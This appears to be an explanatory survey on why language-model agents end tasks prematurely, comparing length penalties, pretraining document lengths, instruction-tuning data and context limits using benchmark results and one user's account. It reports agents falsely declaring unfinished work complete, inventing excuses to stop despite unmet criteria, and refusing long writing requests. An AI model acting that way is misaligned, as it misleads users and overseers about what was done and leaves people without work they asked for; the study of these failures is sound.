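# Why language models stop work early: reward, pretraining and context limits compared

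## What counts as stopping early, and what could cause it

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers increasingly run these models as agents: the model receives a task, calls tools such as a search engine or a command line, reads the results and continues until the task ends. Agents often stop too soon. For example, they deliver half of a software library or close a support case without fixing the fault, even though they have plenty of budget left and nobody told them to stop. Researchers call this premature or early termination. It is different from "early stopping" in machine learning, where an engineer halts a training run before the model overfits its data.

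The candidate causes come from every stage of training. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token across a very large collection of documents. It learns grammar, facts and where different kinds of text tend to end. Instruction tuning, which usually comes next, is supervised training on example requests and answers. It teaches the model to answer a question and then stop. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself. Each complete attempt, or rollout, receives a score (the reward), and training makes the token choices of high-scoring rollouts more likely. Some rewards include a length penalty, a deduction that grows with the tokens, turns or time used.

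The context window is the maximum amount of text a model can take into account at once. An agent's history of tool calls and results takes up part of this window. When the window fills up, the run must end or a program must replace the older history with a summary, which is called compaction.

### How a run ends

At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including a stop token that ends the text when generated. For plain text, this is the whole mechanism, and no separate module checks whether the work is finished.

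The stop hazard is the probability that a model stops at a given step if it has not stopped before. If the hazard at step *t* is *h*ₜ, a run survives *n* steps with probability (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…(1 − *h*ₙ). A constant hazard of 1% per step leaves about 37% of runs still going after 100 steps and 16% after 180, so a model that rarely stops too early at any single step can still abandon most of its long tasks.

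In an agent, the stop token ends only a turn. The harness, the program that runs the model's tools and manages its history, then either starts another turn or ends the loop. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examined how seventeen widely used agent frameworks make that choice. Thirteen rely on a signal that the model generates. Three rely on the framework's own code, such as a stop event that the developer programs or a cap on the number of rounds. The documentation for the remaining framework does not make clear which approach it uses. The paper選 chose the frameworks for coverage rather than sampling them, so 13 in 17 is not an estimate for the whole field.

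The signal that the job is over is most often a turn without a tool call. In Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, according to its documentation, "turns continue until Claude produces output with no tool calls", and OpenAI's equivalent has nearly the same rule. Other frameworks give the model a dedicated tool for ending the job, often named "finish". A couple of them search the model's text for an agreed phrase.

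Under the no-tool-call rule, a model that writes that it will now run the tests but omits the command ends the job. Wang and colleagues ran eight models through twelve scripted scenarios, and under this rule 45.5% of the runs stalled because the agent wrote text when it needed to act. Some of what looks like quitting may therefore be a formatting error. Status records can hide the difference. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, records a text-only turn as "finished", which its code defines as having completed the current task, although it also has a separate status for an agent that is stuck.

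### Three conditions

From here on, an early stop means that the model's own output ends the run while requested work is still open, resources remain, and continuing would have helped. Calling this the model's "choice" means only that no outside limit ended the run. Wang and colleagues give an example from a simulated telecom help desk. The task required a connection of at least 200 megabits per second and the last measurement was 27.5, but the model called its completion tool, and the harness stopped the run.

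Truncation happens when something outside the model cuts the run off. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) reports both truncation and voluntary stopping in one experiment. Of 60 agent runs with a budget of five million tokens each, 21 ended because the budget ran out, and the other 39 ended after the agent marked the task complete. One agent submitted a partial file of 49 answers with nearly 4.95 million tokens unspent. When the experimenters stopped enforcing the budget, some agents improved substantially, but the agents' products generally still fell short of what the underlying models could do directly.

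Refusal also leaves work open and budget unspent, but the model declines because it was trained to treat the task as off limits. Counting refusals as early stops would make the count harder to interpret. Questions to the user are harder to classify. Stopping to ask is good practice if the answer would change the work. But when the user has asked for the whole job and left, "Shall I continue?" is hard to distinguish from quitting, and the harness handles it like any other turn without a tool call.

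Studies seldom verify the third condition, that more work would have helped. An agent that has run out of ideas and admits it loses nothing by stopping, so a test of this condition has to use tasks where the agent could still make progress. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) comes close. It started agents from incomplete but recoverable checkpoints and counted how often they ended the task without support for their claim to be done. This happened in 40 of 66 runs under an ordinary controller. It happened in none under a rule that lets an agent end only when it can present evidence of completion, though the rule had drawbacks elsewhere. The 61% rate under the ordinary controller is high, but the checkpoints were designed to tempt agents to stop early, so it is little evidence of how often agents reach such points on their own.

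### How often it happens

Benchmarks with long tasks are more informative for that. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tests fourteen models on 47 simulated cases of patient advocacy, the administrative work of getting a patient the care that a clinician has recommended. In one case, a woman's walker has broken beyond repair. The agent must find out who prescribes a new one, who pays for it and who supplies it, make sure it is delivered, and arrange follow-up for her other needs. The brief includes the instruction "Do not stop at finding equipment or starting a request." A known safe route through this case takes 27 operations. Agents have 150 actions, the prompt shows how many are left, and a finish tool closes the case.

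Of 1,974 runs, 1,053 left at least one required outcome unmet. In 744 of those, the agent called finish, and 219 reached the action limit. Only 3% of the early finishes contained no operation. Among the 834 incomplete runs that ended before the limit, 330 lacked only a piece of information, such as a fact or a document. In the other 504, the agent still had to carry out an operation or complete a form.

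Models differ widely in how long they keep working. Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 46 steps per case, and all 87 of its incomplete runs ended before the 150-action limit. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, reached the limit in 54% of its runs but still had the lowest completion rate of the fourteen models, so persistence alone doesn't ensure that an agent finishes.

The 744 finishes may not all meet the third condition. A verifier had proved for each case that a safe route to all required outcomes existed, so there was always something left to gain, but the agent might not have found it. When the experimenters gave Gemini 3.7 Flash a verified route, the share of its runs that passed every check rose from 29.8% to 91.5%, and Vasudevan and colleagues conclude that agents fail to finish mainly because they do not find a route. In some of the 744 cases, the agent may have stopped because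 it saw no next step. Nobody made the agents continue, so the figure is best read as an upper limit on the number of early stops in the strict sense.

After every action, the benchmark rebuilds a compact case file of everything the agent has learned and puts it in the prompt with only the eight most recent exchanges. Little history accumulates, so a filling context window is a poor explanation for these finishes, although behavior learned in training under a tight window could still contribute.

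Coding agents also stop early, but in a different mix of ways. *NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long, Pu and colleagues, 2025) set agents 104 tasks with no limit on the number of rounds. In each task, the agent got an empty workspace and a requirements document, averaging about 18,800 tokens, and had to build a complete, installable Python library. The benchmark counts an early termination when the agent calls finish in fewer than 100 turns, and a non-finish when the agent never calls finish because it halts to wait for the user or the session times out.

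| Model | Finish before 100 turns | Never called finish | Mean turns | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.0% | 46.2% | 70.2 | 13.8% |
| GPT-5 | 13.4% | 84.5% | 78.4 | 21.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1.9% | 180.7 | 37.0% |

Whether questions count as early stops matters most for GPT-5. Ding and colleagues report that it tended to set up part of the library and then wait for a go-ahead that could not come. GPT-5 ranks worst in the table if those halts count as early stops, but looks fairly diligent if they are treated as questions. They attribute this behaviour to alignment toward working alongside a person, and Qwen3-Thinking's quick finishes to overconfidence, a false belief that the work was complete. They did not run a separate experiment to test either explanation.

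The 100-turn cutoff is also crude. By this measure Claude Sonnet 4 never stopped early, yet it called finish on about 98% of the tasks and passed the full test suite on five of the 104, so nearly all the libraries it declared finished were wrong or incomplete. The tests were hidden, so many of those failures are presumably bugs it had no way of noticing. But a library abandoned at turn 120 with a module missing would not count as an early stop either. Conversely, a small library finished quickly and well would count as one, but such cases cannot explain much of Qwen3-Thinking's 49%, given its scores.

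There is also some evidence here on the third condition. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pass rate climbed steadily as the experimenters raised the cap on rounds from 50 to 200, and then flattened. For that model at least, the second hundred rounds improve results, and an agent that finishes at round 70 could probably have done better by continuing. All of these models date from 2025, but the finishes in *BABA-Bench* come largely from models a generation newer, so the behaviour did not disappear with the next round of training.

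### What a user saw, and the explanations on offer

Benchmark counts rarely show what a model writes when it stops early. One user who gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 large autonomous jobs published a fuller description in 2026. The account has no counts or comparison runs, and it reflects one person's tasks and prompts. It is still worth examining in detail because most of the current hypotheses appear in it or in the replies.

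According to this account, the models made up weak reasons for stopping, skipped large parts of a task and ignored instructions to continue until some condition was met. The problem was worst on big, difficult tasks that the user had not split into pieces, and somewhat worse when the request was vague. It also appeared when the model only had to improve an easily measured number, especially after a stretch without progress. In the most telling cases, the user had specified a stopping criterion, and the model checked it, found that it was not met, and stopped anyway with an excuse. When made to continue, the model made further progress. When asked about the behaviour, the models often described it as undesirable. Better instructions and a better harness mostly got around the problem, though it tended to reappear at another level of the work.

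A simple misjudgement of progress does not explain those cases well, since the model had just recorded that the work was unfinished. The user mainly suspects the length penalty. If training tasks are shorter than the jobs people later assign, and the extra progress on a long job is hard to score, stopping sooner may have earned more reward than the user would like. The context window may also contribute. If many training rollouts ran in harnesses without compaction, running out of context meant failure, and the model may have learned to wrap up before that happened. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before its window was full. The user saw this much less in Opus 4.6 with a one-million-token window, but that model also stopped well before compaction was near.

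Erratic judgement would cause early stops even without a bias toward stopping, because one mistaken decision to stop ends the work, while one mistaken decision to be more thorough only adds a few steps and goes unnoticed. The user doubts that this explains most of the effect, because the early stops persisted under emphatic instructions to be thorough, and the opposite error, an absurdly thorough agent, never appeared. In projects with several instances of a model, one instance sometimes wrote in a shared document that the whole project was complete, and the others accepted this despite evidence to the contrary. Training against endless loops may also have made models generally more willing to stop whenever progress stalls.

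The replies added causes from other stages of training. One attributed much of the behaviour to pretraining, where the model learned to complete text like a story, which ends once it reaches a resolution. Another was that short documents and short rollouts outnumber long ones in the training mix and none exceeds the context window, so the model has had no practice at very long work. A third, based on hearsay, was that graders in reinforcement learning commonly check only part of the task. If so, doing the unchecked part brings no reward, and training gives the model no incentive to do it even without a penalty on length.

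One reply reported the opposite. Its writer, who works on weather forecasting, found that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 continued too readily, treating a busy user's sign-off as permission to launch the next batch of computations. So training did not give these models a uniform tendency to stop early. But those runs were short exchanges with an obvious next step, while the early stops came in sprawling jobs where the next step was hard to find.

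### The question as a counterfactual

All of these explanations can fit the same transcript. A length penalty, a partial grader or pretraining on short documents could each produce an agent that quits halfway with a weak excuse, so reading more transcripts will not show which one was responsible. To test whether the reward is the cause, one would change it, keep the pretraining data, example answers and context limits the same, and see whether the agent still stops early.

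Write *S*(*P*, *D*, *R*, *C*) for the share of runs that end in an early stop, given pretraining data *P*, demonstration answers *D*, reward *R* and context limits *C*. The contribution of the reward is then

*S*(*P*, *D*, *R*, *C*) − *S*(*P*, *D*, *R′*, *C*),

where *R′* is a reward under which stopping early no longer pays. If the difference is nearly as large as the first term, the behaviour depended on the reward. If it is close to zero, the cause lies elsewhere. The same subtraction works for each of the other three.

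What the experiment can show depends on the choice of *R′*. A reward that only drops the length penalty and grades the whole task removes an incentive to stop. A reward that gives a large bonus for every extra hour of work adds an incentive to continue, and it could well suppress a habit that came from pretraining. An experiment with the second kind of reward would show that reward can fix early stopping, but not that reward caused it.

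The contributions of different causes also don't have to add up to the total. Suppose, with invented figures, that changing the reward cuts early stops from 40% of runs to 10%, and that training with a much larger context window instead does the same. Each change removes 30 of the 40 points, and those contributions sum to 60. This can happen if long rollouts scored badly only because they ran out of room, since changing either the reward or the window would then remove the effect. In that case, there may be no good answer to what percentage of early stopping is due to the reward.

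A context limit can affect where a run ends in three ways. It can cut the run off, which is truncation, not early stopping. The model can also stop in response to signs in its text that little room is left, whether or not that is true. People have begun to use the term "context anxiety" for cases where a model wraps up because of a wrong estimate of the room it has left. Finally, the limit can shape training by making long rollouts fail, which can leave a tendency to stop early that persists after the limit is removed.

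*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) gives fairly clear evidence that a stated limit can determine when a model stops. The experimenters had agents answer questions using a source that kept failing, and told them how many actions they could take. When the stated limit rose from eight to sixteen, the agents answered on the sixteenth action instead of the eighth, made about twice as many calls to the useless source and succeeded no more often. These agents didn't stop early, since they used all their actions. But a model that follows a stated limit this closely would presumably stop too soon if it took the limit to be nearer than it was.

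Changing the conditions of a run without retraining the model can distinguish the three roles. Raising the real limit removes truncations. Changing only what the prompt says about the remaining room shifts stops that depend on the model's belief about it. A habit left over from training may respond to neither change, and from the outside it would then look much like the effect of a length penalty. The user observed that Opus 4.5 stopped just short of its window, which is what a believed limit would produce. Opus 4.6 stopped with most of its million tokens unused, which a believed limit would not produce unless the model badly misjudged the room it had. This comparison is loose because the two models differ in training as well as window size.

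## What pretraining teaches about where a text ends

A model first learns about stopping during pretraining. Developers place an end marker after each document, and the model learns to predict it just as it predicts words. Suppose a thousand documents in the training data are alike up to some point, and three end there. The model's prediction error is lowest if it gives the end marker a probability of 0.3% at that point. Ordinary next-token training therefore produces a stop hazard without anyone designing it.

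### From document lengths to a stop hazard

Let *L* be the length of a text in tokens and *h*(*t*) the hazard at token *t*. A text can only end at *t* if it did not end at any earlier token, so

*P*(*L* = *t*) = *h*(*t*) × ∏ (1 − *h*(*s*)),

where the product runs over every *s* below *t*. Solving for the hazard gives *h*(*t*) = *P*(*L* = *t*) / *P*(*L* ≥ *t*), the number of documents that end at *t* divided by the number that get at least that far.

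This limits one argument from the replies to the user's account, that models stop early because short documents outnumber long ones. A 244-token page raises the hazard near token 244 but has no direct effect on the hazard at token 5,000. Only documents that reach token 5,000 count there, and most of those continue well past it.

The formula is also a simplification, since a model conditions on the text and not just on a token count. The model's hazard is high after "Yours sincerely" and a name, and close to zero in the middle of a sentence. *h*(*t*) is the average of this hazard over all the texts that reach token *t*.

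Document lengths tend to have a heavy tail, so a few very long documents hold a large share of the text. The standard simple model is the Pareto distribution, in which the share of documents longer than *t* is proportional to *t*⁻ᵃ. Under this model, the hazard, which is the chance that a document that has reached token *t* ends there, is about *a*/*t*. With *a* = 1.5, the hazard is 0.0015 per token at token 1,000, 0.00015 at token 10,000 and 0.000015 at token 100,000. The longer a text has run, the longer it will probably go on. One that has reached token 100,000 has, on average, another 200,000 tokens to come.

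If an agent's stops came from a pure length prior of this kind, they would become rarer per token as the run went on but would not disappear. An agent that adds 1,000 tokens per step would still have a 1.5% chance of stopping at each step around token 100,000, and about 65% of the runs that got that far would end before token 200,000. But a length prior can't explain a cluster of stops just before the context window fills up, which the user reported for Opus 4.5.

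### How long the documents are

Document lengths in recent open corpora have heavy tails. Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, surveyed thirteen public corpora. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a collection from German academic websites, and *The KL3M Data Project* (2025) describes a collection free of copyright problems that includes court filings, regulations and patents. Their median document lengths differ far more than differences in how they count tokens could explain.

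| Documents | Median length in tokens |
|---|---|
| Web corpus, Freeburg | 244 |
| German academic web pages, *RefinedGAW* | 337 |
| German academic PDFs, *RefinedGAW* | 1,292 |
| All sources, *KL3M* | 1,855 |
| Books corpus, Freeburg | 77,297 |

The *KL3M* figures provide a rough check of the Pareto example. More than one document in six exceeds 8,000 tokens, and nearly one in 40 has at least 32,000. The share of documents above a given length therefore falls by a factor of about 6.7 when that length rises fourfold, which gives an exponent of about 1.4. The same calculation between the median and 8,000 tokens gives only about 0.75, so no single Pareto curve fits the whole collection. The hazard still falls with length in both ranges, from roughly 0.0002 per token around token 4,000 to 0.00009 around token 16,000.

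Whether pretraining data is "mostly short" depends on whether you count documents or tokens. Foppiano (2026), in *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, analysed 7.9 million PDFs from the web archive Common Crawl and found that 3% of the PDFs containing text held half of the tokens. In *RefinedGAW*, a quarter of the tokens are in documents of at least 131,072 tokens. A model trained on such data gets a lot of practice at continuing long text, even though the typical document is short.

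Books, however, have almost vanished from the open mixtures. According to Freeburg, they made up about 15% of The Pile in 2020, 4.5% of the mixture for Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023 and 0.2% of Dolma in 2024, and Dolma 3 has no book source at all. Over the same period, developers have added text from PDFs. The mixtures behind the leading commercial models may be quite different.

Some of the length prior also comes from file-size limits in data collection. Until March 2025, Common Crawl kept only the first mebibyte of each file. Foppiano calculates that this cut off 23% of the PDFs, which held 63% of the text. Most of the cut files drop out altogether, rather than adding reports with an end marker in the middle, because PyMuPDF, the more forgiving of the two text extractors in the study, got no text from 72% of them. The current cap of five mebibytes would still cut off files with 30%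 of the text.

Cleaning, by contrast, makes the average document longer. In *Programming Every Example* (2024), an automatic cleaning method raised the average document length in the web corpus RedPajama-V2 from 1,217 tokens to more than 2,000, largely because very short pages became rarer.

### Splitting and packing

Models train on sequences of a fixed length, which rarely matches the length of a document. Freeburg's example is *Moby-Dick*, which has 283,267 tokens without its chapter headings. A training window of 8,192 tokens splits it into 35 fragments. Freeburg describes this window size as still the most common in pretraining.

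Only the last fragment contains the book's ending. The other 34 break off without an end marker, so the cuts don't train the model to stop at token 8,192, but they do hide the book's length. If the first fragment starts at the top of a window, the last one begins in the middle of the story and ends 4,739 tokens later. A model trained this way cannot learn the hazard at token 200,000, because no training example contains that much text. It can still learn what the last pages of a novel look like. Splitting therefore weakens the length prior but leaves cues in the content intact.

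Most web pages, by contrast, have fewer than 4,000 tokens, as *DataSculpt* (2024) reports, so developers have to join several to fill a long training sequence. If they cut the joined text at fixed intervals, they also split documents that would have fitted whole. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (2024) avoids this with best-fit packing, which splits only documents longer than a sequence and keeps the rest whole. On web text with sequences of 2,048 tokens, this method needed only 0.0024% more sequences than cutting at fixed intervals.

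Whichever way developers pack the data, where a text ends has little to do with where the window ends. Documents end anywhere in the window, and many long ones break off at the end of it with no end marker. Pretraining therefore does little to teach a model to finish a text when its window is nearly full.

### Learning to predict the end

In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) studied how learning to predict endings can affect a model. They trained pairs of small networks on the same data, one with an end marker after each example and one without, and tested both on sequences longer than any in training. To assess what the networks wrote separately from when they stopped, the researchers blocked the end marker during the test and cut each output at the best length.

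The first task was to close nested brackets in the right order. The networks were LSTMs, an older type that reads a sequence one token at a time and updates an internal state. On sequences about ten times longer than those in training, the networks trained without end markers scored between 0.86 and 0.98, depending on how deeply the brackets could nest. The networks trained with end markers scored between 0.60 and 0.68, even though the test didn't require them to predict where a sequence ended.

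Their internal states suggest why. Both kinds of network formed a cluster of states for each arrangement of open brackets. In the networks that had to predict endings, the states also drifted from one side of each cluster to the other as the sequence went on, in effect tracking position. Newman and colleagues call these stretched clusters length manifolds. On sequences longer than any in training, the states piled up at the ends of the clusters or left them, and the predictions got worse.

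The second task, SCAN, was to translate commands such as "walk left twice" into sequences of actions. On this task, the states of the LSTMs trained to predict the end marker got stuck once that marker became the most likely token. The paper calls this a length attractor.

Newman and colleagues repeated the SCAN test with transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. After training on outputs of up to 40 actions, a transformer that could emit the end marker got none of the longer test sequences right. With the marker blocked and the output cut at the correct length, the score rose to 97%. The paper gives the unblocked scores only for reference, but the gap resembles a small-scale early stop, since the model got the ending wrong even though it could produce nearly all the remaining actions.

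This experiment is very different from an agent abandoning a software project. In SCAN, every training output ended by the cutoff, so giving a probability close to one to ending at that point was correct for the training data. A corpus with a heavy tail of lengths has no such ceiling. In German-to-English translation, a more natural task, training without end markers gave no consistent advantage on long sentences, perhaps because ordinary sentences contain other hints about their length. The SCAN experiment still suggests that a hard ceiling on training lengths can make a capable model stop too soon. If language models learn such a ceiling, it more likely comes from a later stage of training than from pretraining on whole documents.

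### Imitating how reports and stories end

According to the reply that attributed early stopping to pretraining, a model stops when its output begins to read like the end of a report or a story, not when it reaches a certain number of tokens.

The two versions are compatible, because different patterns of stops can produce the same average hazard. A hazard of 0.000015 at token 100,000 could mean either that every token carries the same tiny risk, or that one position in 33,000 looks like a proper ending and the text stops at half of those positions and nowhere else.

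An agent's transcript probably contains far more points where a text might end than a book does, because agents sum up what they have done, report that the tests pass and describe the state of the project. To use invented figures, if an agent wrote such a passage every 5,000 tokens and stopped after one in ten of them, only about 12% of its runs would reach token 100,000. Stopping at these points does little harm in ordinary documents, but it could end most long jobs early.

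Unlike a length prior, this version predicts that stops should follow passages that read like conclusions, wherever those occur in the run. At a fixed token count, inserting a closing paragraph should make a stop more likely, and removing one should make it less likely. Models that have had only pretraining should show the effect too. This explanation fits the user's report that one instance would write that the whole project was complete and the others would go along with it. It fits less well with stops after a stretch without progress, since stories seldom end where nothing is happening, although a progress report might.

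Some evidence suggests that models with only pretraining use explicit signs of structure. When Freeburg deleted chapter headings and similar lines from long texts, five such models predicted the following prose less well. Changing how the headings were marked up made no measurable difference. The deletion result shows that a short line marking a boundary affects what these models predict next, although it concerns the start of a new part rather than the end of a text.

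The pretraining explanation is weak where it extends from documents to agents, because ordinary prose has no equivalent of a finish call. A model may well apply what it learned about where texts end when it chooses a finish tool, but that is an assumption.

### Base models run on

Base models have had only pretraining, so they offer a more direct check on whether pretraining on its own makes models stop too soon. They are better known for running on than for giving clipped answers. For example, a base model may follow a request for one recipe with a request for another instead of answering it.

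Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) provide indirect evidence in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. To find out how small a change would make a base model follow instructions, they wrote three rules by hand that adjust the next-token probabilities of Llama-2-7B. One rule steadily raises the score of the end marker as the answer grows, by 15 points over 250 tokens. Another penalises words already used in the answer. The third shifts the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts, for example making "I" less likely.

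A score of *s* multiplies a token's odds by *e*ˢ relative to a token with no adjustment. At token 100, the end marker has a score of 6, which multiplies its odds by about 400. Just before token 250, the factor is about 3 million. Every answer ended before that point.

Hewitt and colleagues then had an automatic judge compare the answers with those of an instruction-tuned version of the same model. A score of 50% would mean equal quality.

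| Version of Llama-2-7B | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Base model | 2.4% |
| With all three rules | 24.4% |
| Without the end rule | 10.4% |
| Without the repetition rule | 14.3% |
| Without the fixed shifts | 16.3% |

Removing the end rule lowered answer quality the most, probably because the base model's chance of stopping after a complete answer is too low, so it continues and spoils a decent answer. However, the paper doesn't report how long the answers became without the rule. The weights were also set by hand, so a weaker rule might have worked as well. And because the answers were under 250 tokens, the result may not apply to the chance of stopping late in a long task.

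The same paper shows how easily later training changes a base model's behaviour. Training on 1,030 answers without their questions raised the win rate to 43.3%. Training on only 571 poems raised it to 22.9%, and the resulting model answered ordinary questions in prose. Every example ended with an end marker, so the training also taught the model where an answer stops, though the paper doesn't isolate that effect. To show up in a finished agent, a stopping habit from pretraining would have to persist through much heavier training than this. That could happen if later training rarely covered jobs as long as the ones people assign, but on this evidence pretraining is unlikely to be the whole cause.

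### The winter break hypothesis

At the end of 2023, people tested one pretraining explanation for why GPT-4 seemed to be getting lazy. Users had complained for weeks that it shortened its answers, skipped code or told them to do the work themselves. OpenAI (2023) acknowledged the complaints on 8 December and said that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that the change was not intentional. Someone replied that a model that imitates people and has access to the date might be less useful in winter. Another user, Mike Swoopskee, suggested that GPT-4 had learned from its training data that people slow down in December and put off bigger projects until the new year (Science Times, 2023).

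The hypothesis can be tested by changing only the date in the prompt. Rob Lynch, who worked at a legal data company, gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task many times. Half of the system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a request) gave a date in May, and half gave a date in December. According to results the developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, the mean length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, which is about 5% shorter. Each month had 477 answers, and a *t*-test gave a *p*-value below 2.28 × 10⁻⁷.

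Ian Arawjo, then a researcher at Harvard, could not reproduce the difference. He also objected that the lengths don't follow a normal distribution, which the *t*-test assumes. With a test suited to such data he found no significant effect, according to van der Watt (2023), in *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*

The failed replication is the stronger of Arawjo's two points, because a *t*-test with 477 answers on each side is reliable despite a fair amount of skew. Lynch's figures imply a standard deviation of roughly 630. If the effect were real and as large as Lynch reported, a repeat with 240 answers per month would detect it about 95% of the time. Arawjo reported a sample of 240. If that was the total for both months, the chance falls to about 75%, but his null result is still some evidence against the hypothesis.

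Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told CIO Dive that text written in December might be less detailed than text written in May, but that the difference was small enough to be chance. Even a reliable 5% difference would not have explained users' complaints about missing code, because a slightly shorter program can still be complete.

The laziness also continued after the winter. The makers of aider, a programming tool that works with various language models, had a set of 89 tasks designed to provoke it. In each task the model must reorganise existing code, and it often leaves a comment such as "implement method here" instead of writing the code. *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024) reports that the version OpenAI released in April scored 34% on these tasks and was the laziest GPT-4 Turbo model up to then.

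Changing the edit format had a much larger effect than the date. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes a switch from edits written as a block of text to find and a block to replace it with, to unified diffs, a standard notation for changes to a file. The number of tasks with lazy comments fell from 12 to 4, and the score rose from 20% to 61%. Telling the model that the user was blind, had no hands and would tip $2,000 lowered the scores.

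On the content-based account, a model would leave out less code in a diff because it imitates the conventions of each format. Placeholder comments are common in tutorials and forum answers, but probably rare in diffs, which a program has to apply. However, the model could have learned the same conventions in later training, and the unified diff format may also have been easier for it to use correctly.

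## Short answers learned from instruction-tuning examples

Base models tend to keep generating text, and they learn to answer and stop during instruction tuning. Every example answer ends with a stop token. The model learns to predict this token along with the words, and an error on it counts the same as an error on any word. The model therefore learns when to stop by imitating the examples, without anyone scoring its answers.

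For an answer of *n* tokens, the part of the training loss that concerns stopping is

−log(1 − *h*₁) − log(1 − *h*₂) − … − log(1 − *h*ₙ) − log *h*ₙ₊₁,

where *h* is the stop hazard. The first *n* terms grow if the model was likely to stop in the middle of the answer, and the last grows if it was unlikely to stop at the end.

As in pretraining, the model learns from its examples how likely a text is to end at each point, given that it hasn't ended already. But if no answer in the instruction-tuning set exceeds 2,000 words, that probability must reach 100% by word 2,000, and the model gets no training in continuing past that point.

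### The LongWriter experiment

The chat models of 2024 could read more than 100,000 tokens but rarely wrote more than about 2,000 words. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eight of them for texts of 1,000 to 30,000 words, such as an article on the history of the Roman Empire. Each model's longest output was around 2,000 words. None of the outputs had hit a token limit, so the models themselves had ended the texts.

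To find the cause, the researchers made three training sets from 180,000 chat examples, removing answers above a different length limit for each. They then trained a separate copy of the base model GLM-4-9B on each set.

| Longest answer allowed | Examples kept | Longest output after training |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

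This experiment comes close to changing only the demonstration answers *D*. The three copies had the same pretraining and context window, and no reward was involved. Raising the cap from 1,000 to 2,000 words restored only 1.9% of the examples but doubled the longest output. A few long answers can have this much effect because the model can learn what to do at word 1,500 only from answers that reach it. The cap on examples does not strictly limit output, since the first copy wrote about 100 words past it. The experiment covers only one fairly small model and measured single answers rather than agents' runs.

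The last row of the table implies that answers over 2,000 words made up about 0.1% of the examples (roughly 180 out of 180,000). Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data*, repeat this figure for chat tuning data in general, but it comes from part of one developer's data. Users ask for long texts more often than such answers appear in the examples. In WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT, more than 1% of prompts explicitly requested over 2,000 words.

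Bai and colleagues also got long texts without retraining. Their program AgentWrite has a model plan an article and then prompts it for one paragraph at a time, showing it everything written so far. This increased GPT-4o's output from about 2,000 words to about 20,000. The model could evidently write the later paragraphs when a program kept prompting it for them.

The researchers then used AgentWrite to make 6,000 long example answers and mixed them with the 180,000 ordinary ones. Models trained on the mixture wrote between 10,000 and 20,000 words in a single answer. On requests for 4,000 words or more, GLM-4-9B's score for matching the requested length rose from 0 to 80 out of 100. A score of 0 means the answer was less than a third of the requested length. The model's score on requests for under 500 words hardly changed, so it had learned to fit the length to the request rather than to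 always write more.

How the training program averages the loss also mattered. If it averages within each answer first, a token in a 10,000-token answer counts one-fiftieth as much as a token in a 200-token answer, so the many points where a long answer continues carry little weight. Bai and colleagues found that this hurt performance on long outputs, so they averaged over all tokens instead.

The length of the training examples does not fully explain the limit on output length. The researchers also tried 6,000 texts of 2,000 to 32,000 words from pretraining data, with instructions that a model had written to match, but the score on the longest requests stayed at 0. They attribute this to messy web text and to instructions unlike those of real users. A model's output depends on the text before it, so the model may have learned that this kind of text is long without learning that answers to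 ordinary requests can be long too. Long examples can therefore raise the limit, but only if they resemble the requests and answers for which the developer wants longer outputs.

### How developers raised the limit

Chen and colleagues found that many of the 6,000 AgentWrite examples were poorly suited to teaching a model how long its answers should be. About 71% of the requests didn't specify a length. In one that did, the user asked for 50,000 words but the answer ended after 16,199, so the example demonstrated stopping early. The researchers kept only the 666 examples whose answers came close to the requested length.

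They trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a finished chat model, on these 666 examples and about 13,000 ordinary ones. Its length score rose from 49 to 76. When they used all 6,000 long examples and an equal number of ordinary ones, the score reached only 53. Changing the tendency to give short answers took little training, at least in a model of this size.

In *Language models can self-lengthen to generate long texts*, Quan, Tang and colleagues (2024) at Alibaba trained models to write longer answers using the models' own outputs. Bai and colleagues had argued that this could not work, because those outputs fall under the same length limit. The Alibaba team had one copy of a model write an answer and a second copy expand it in two parts. The program cut the last third off the expanded first part before the model continued, so that the text would not end halfway through. Each round of training on the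 results roughly doubled the length of the outputs. The team reports that the method increased the output length of the Qwen2.5 models from 1,000 words to 8,000.

The same team also tried to get longer texts by changing only how the program picks tokens, for example by setting a minimum length, which blocks the stop token until the text reaches it. People rated the resulting texts much lower beyond 2,000 words. To write well at that length, the models needed either training on long answers or a plan like AgentWrite's.

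LongWriter-Zero, a later project, used reinforcement learning to get long outputs. Rewarding long texts can raise the length limit regardless of what caused it, so success with this method would not be evidence against the example answers being the original cause.

By 2025, some models could write far more than 2,000 words. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on requests for 16 to 8,192 words. A separate test required at least 32,768 words, or roughly the model's maximum output if that was lower. Seven models, all from the Claude and Qwen series, met the target in the longest tenth of their outputs, but only two still met it in the longest quarter. Most of the others stopped far below their token limits.

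### Refusals and partial attempts

A model that falls short on a long request may write as much as it can and run out of material, break off after a partial attempt, or refuse and claim that it cannot write so much. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues call the last two "lazy strategies". These become much more common when the requested length exceeds 4,096 words, and they make up over 10% of responses, averaged across models, when it is 8,192 words.

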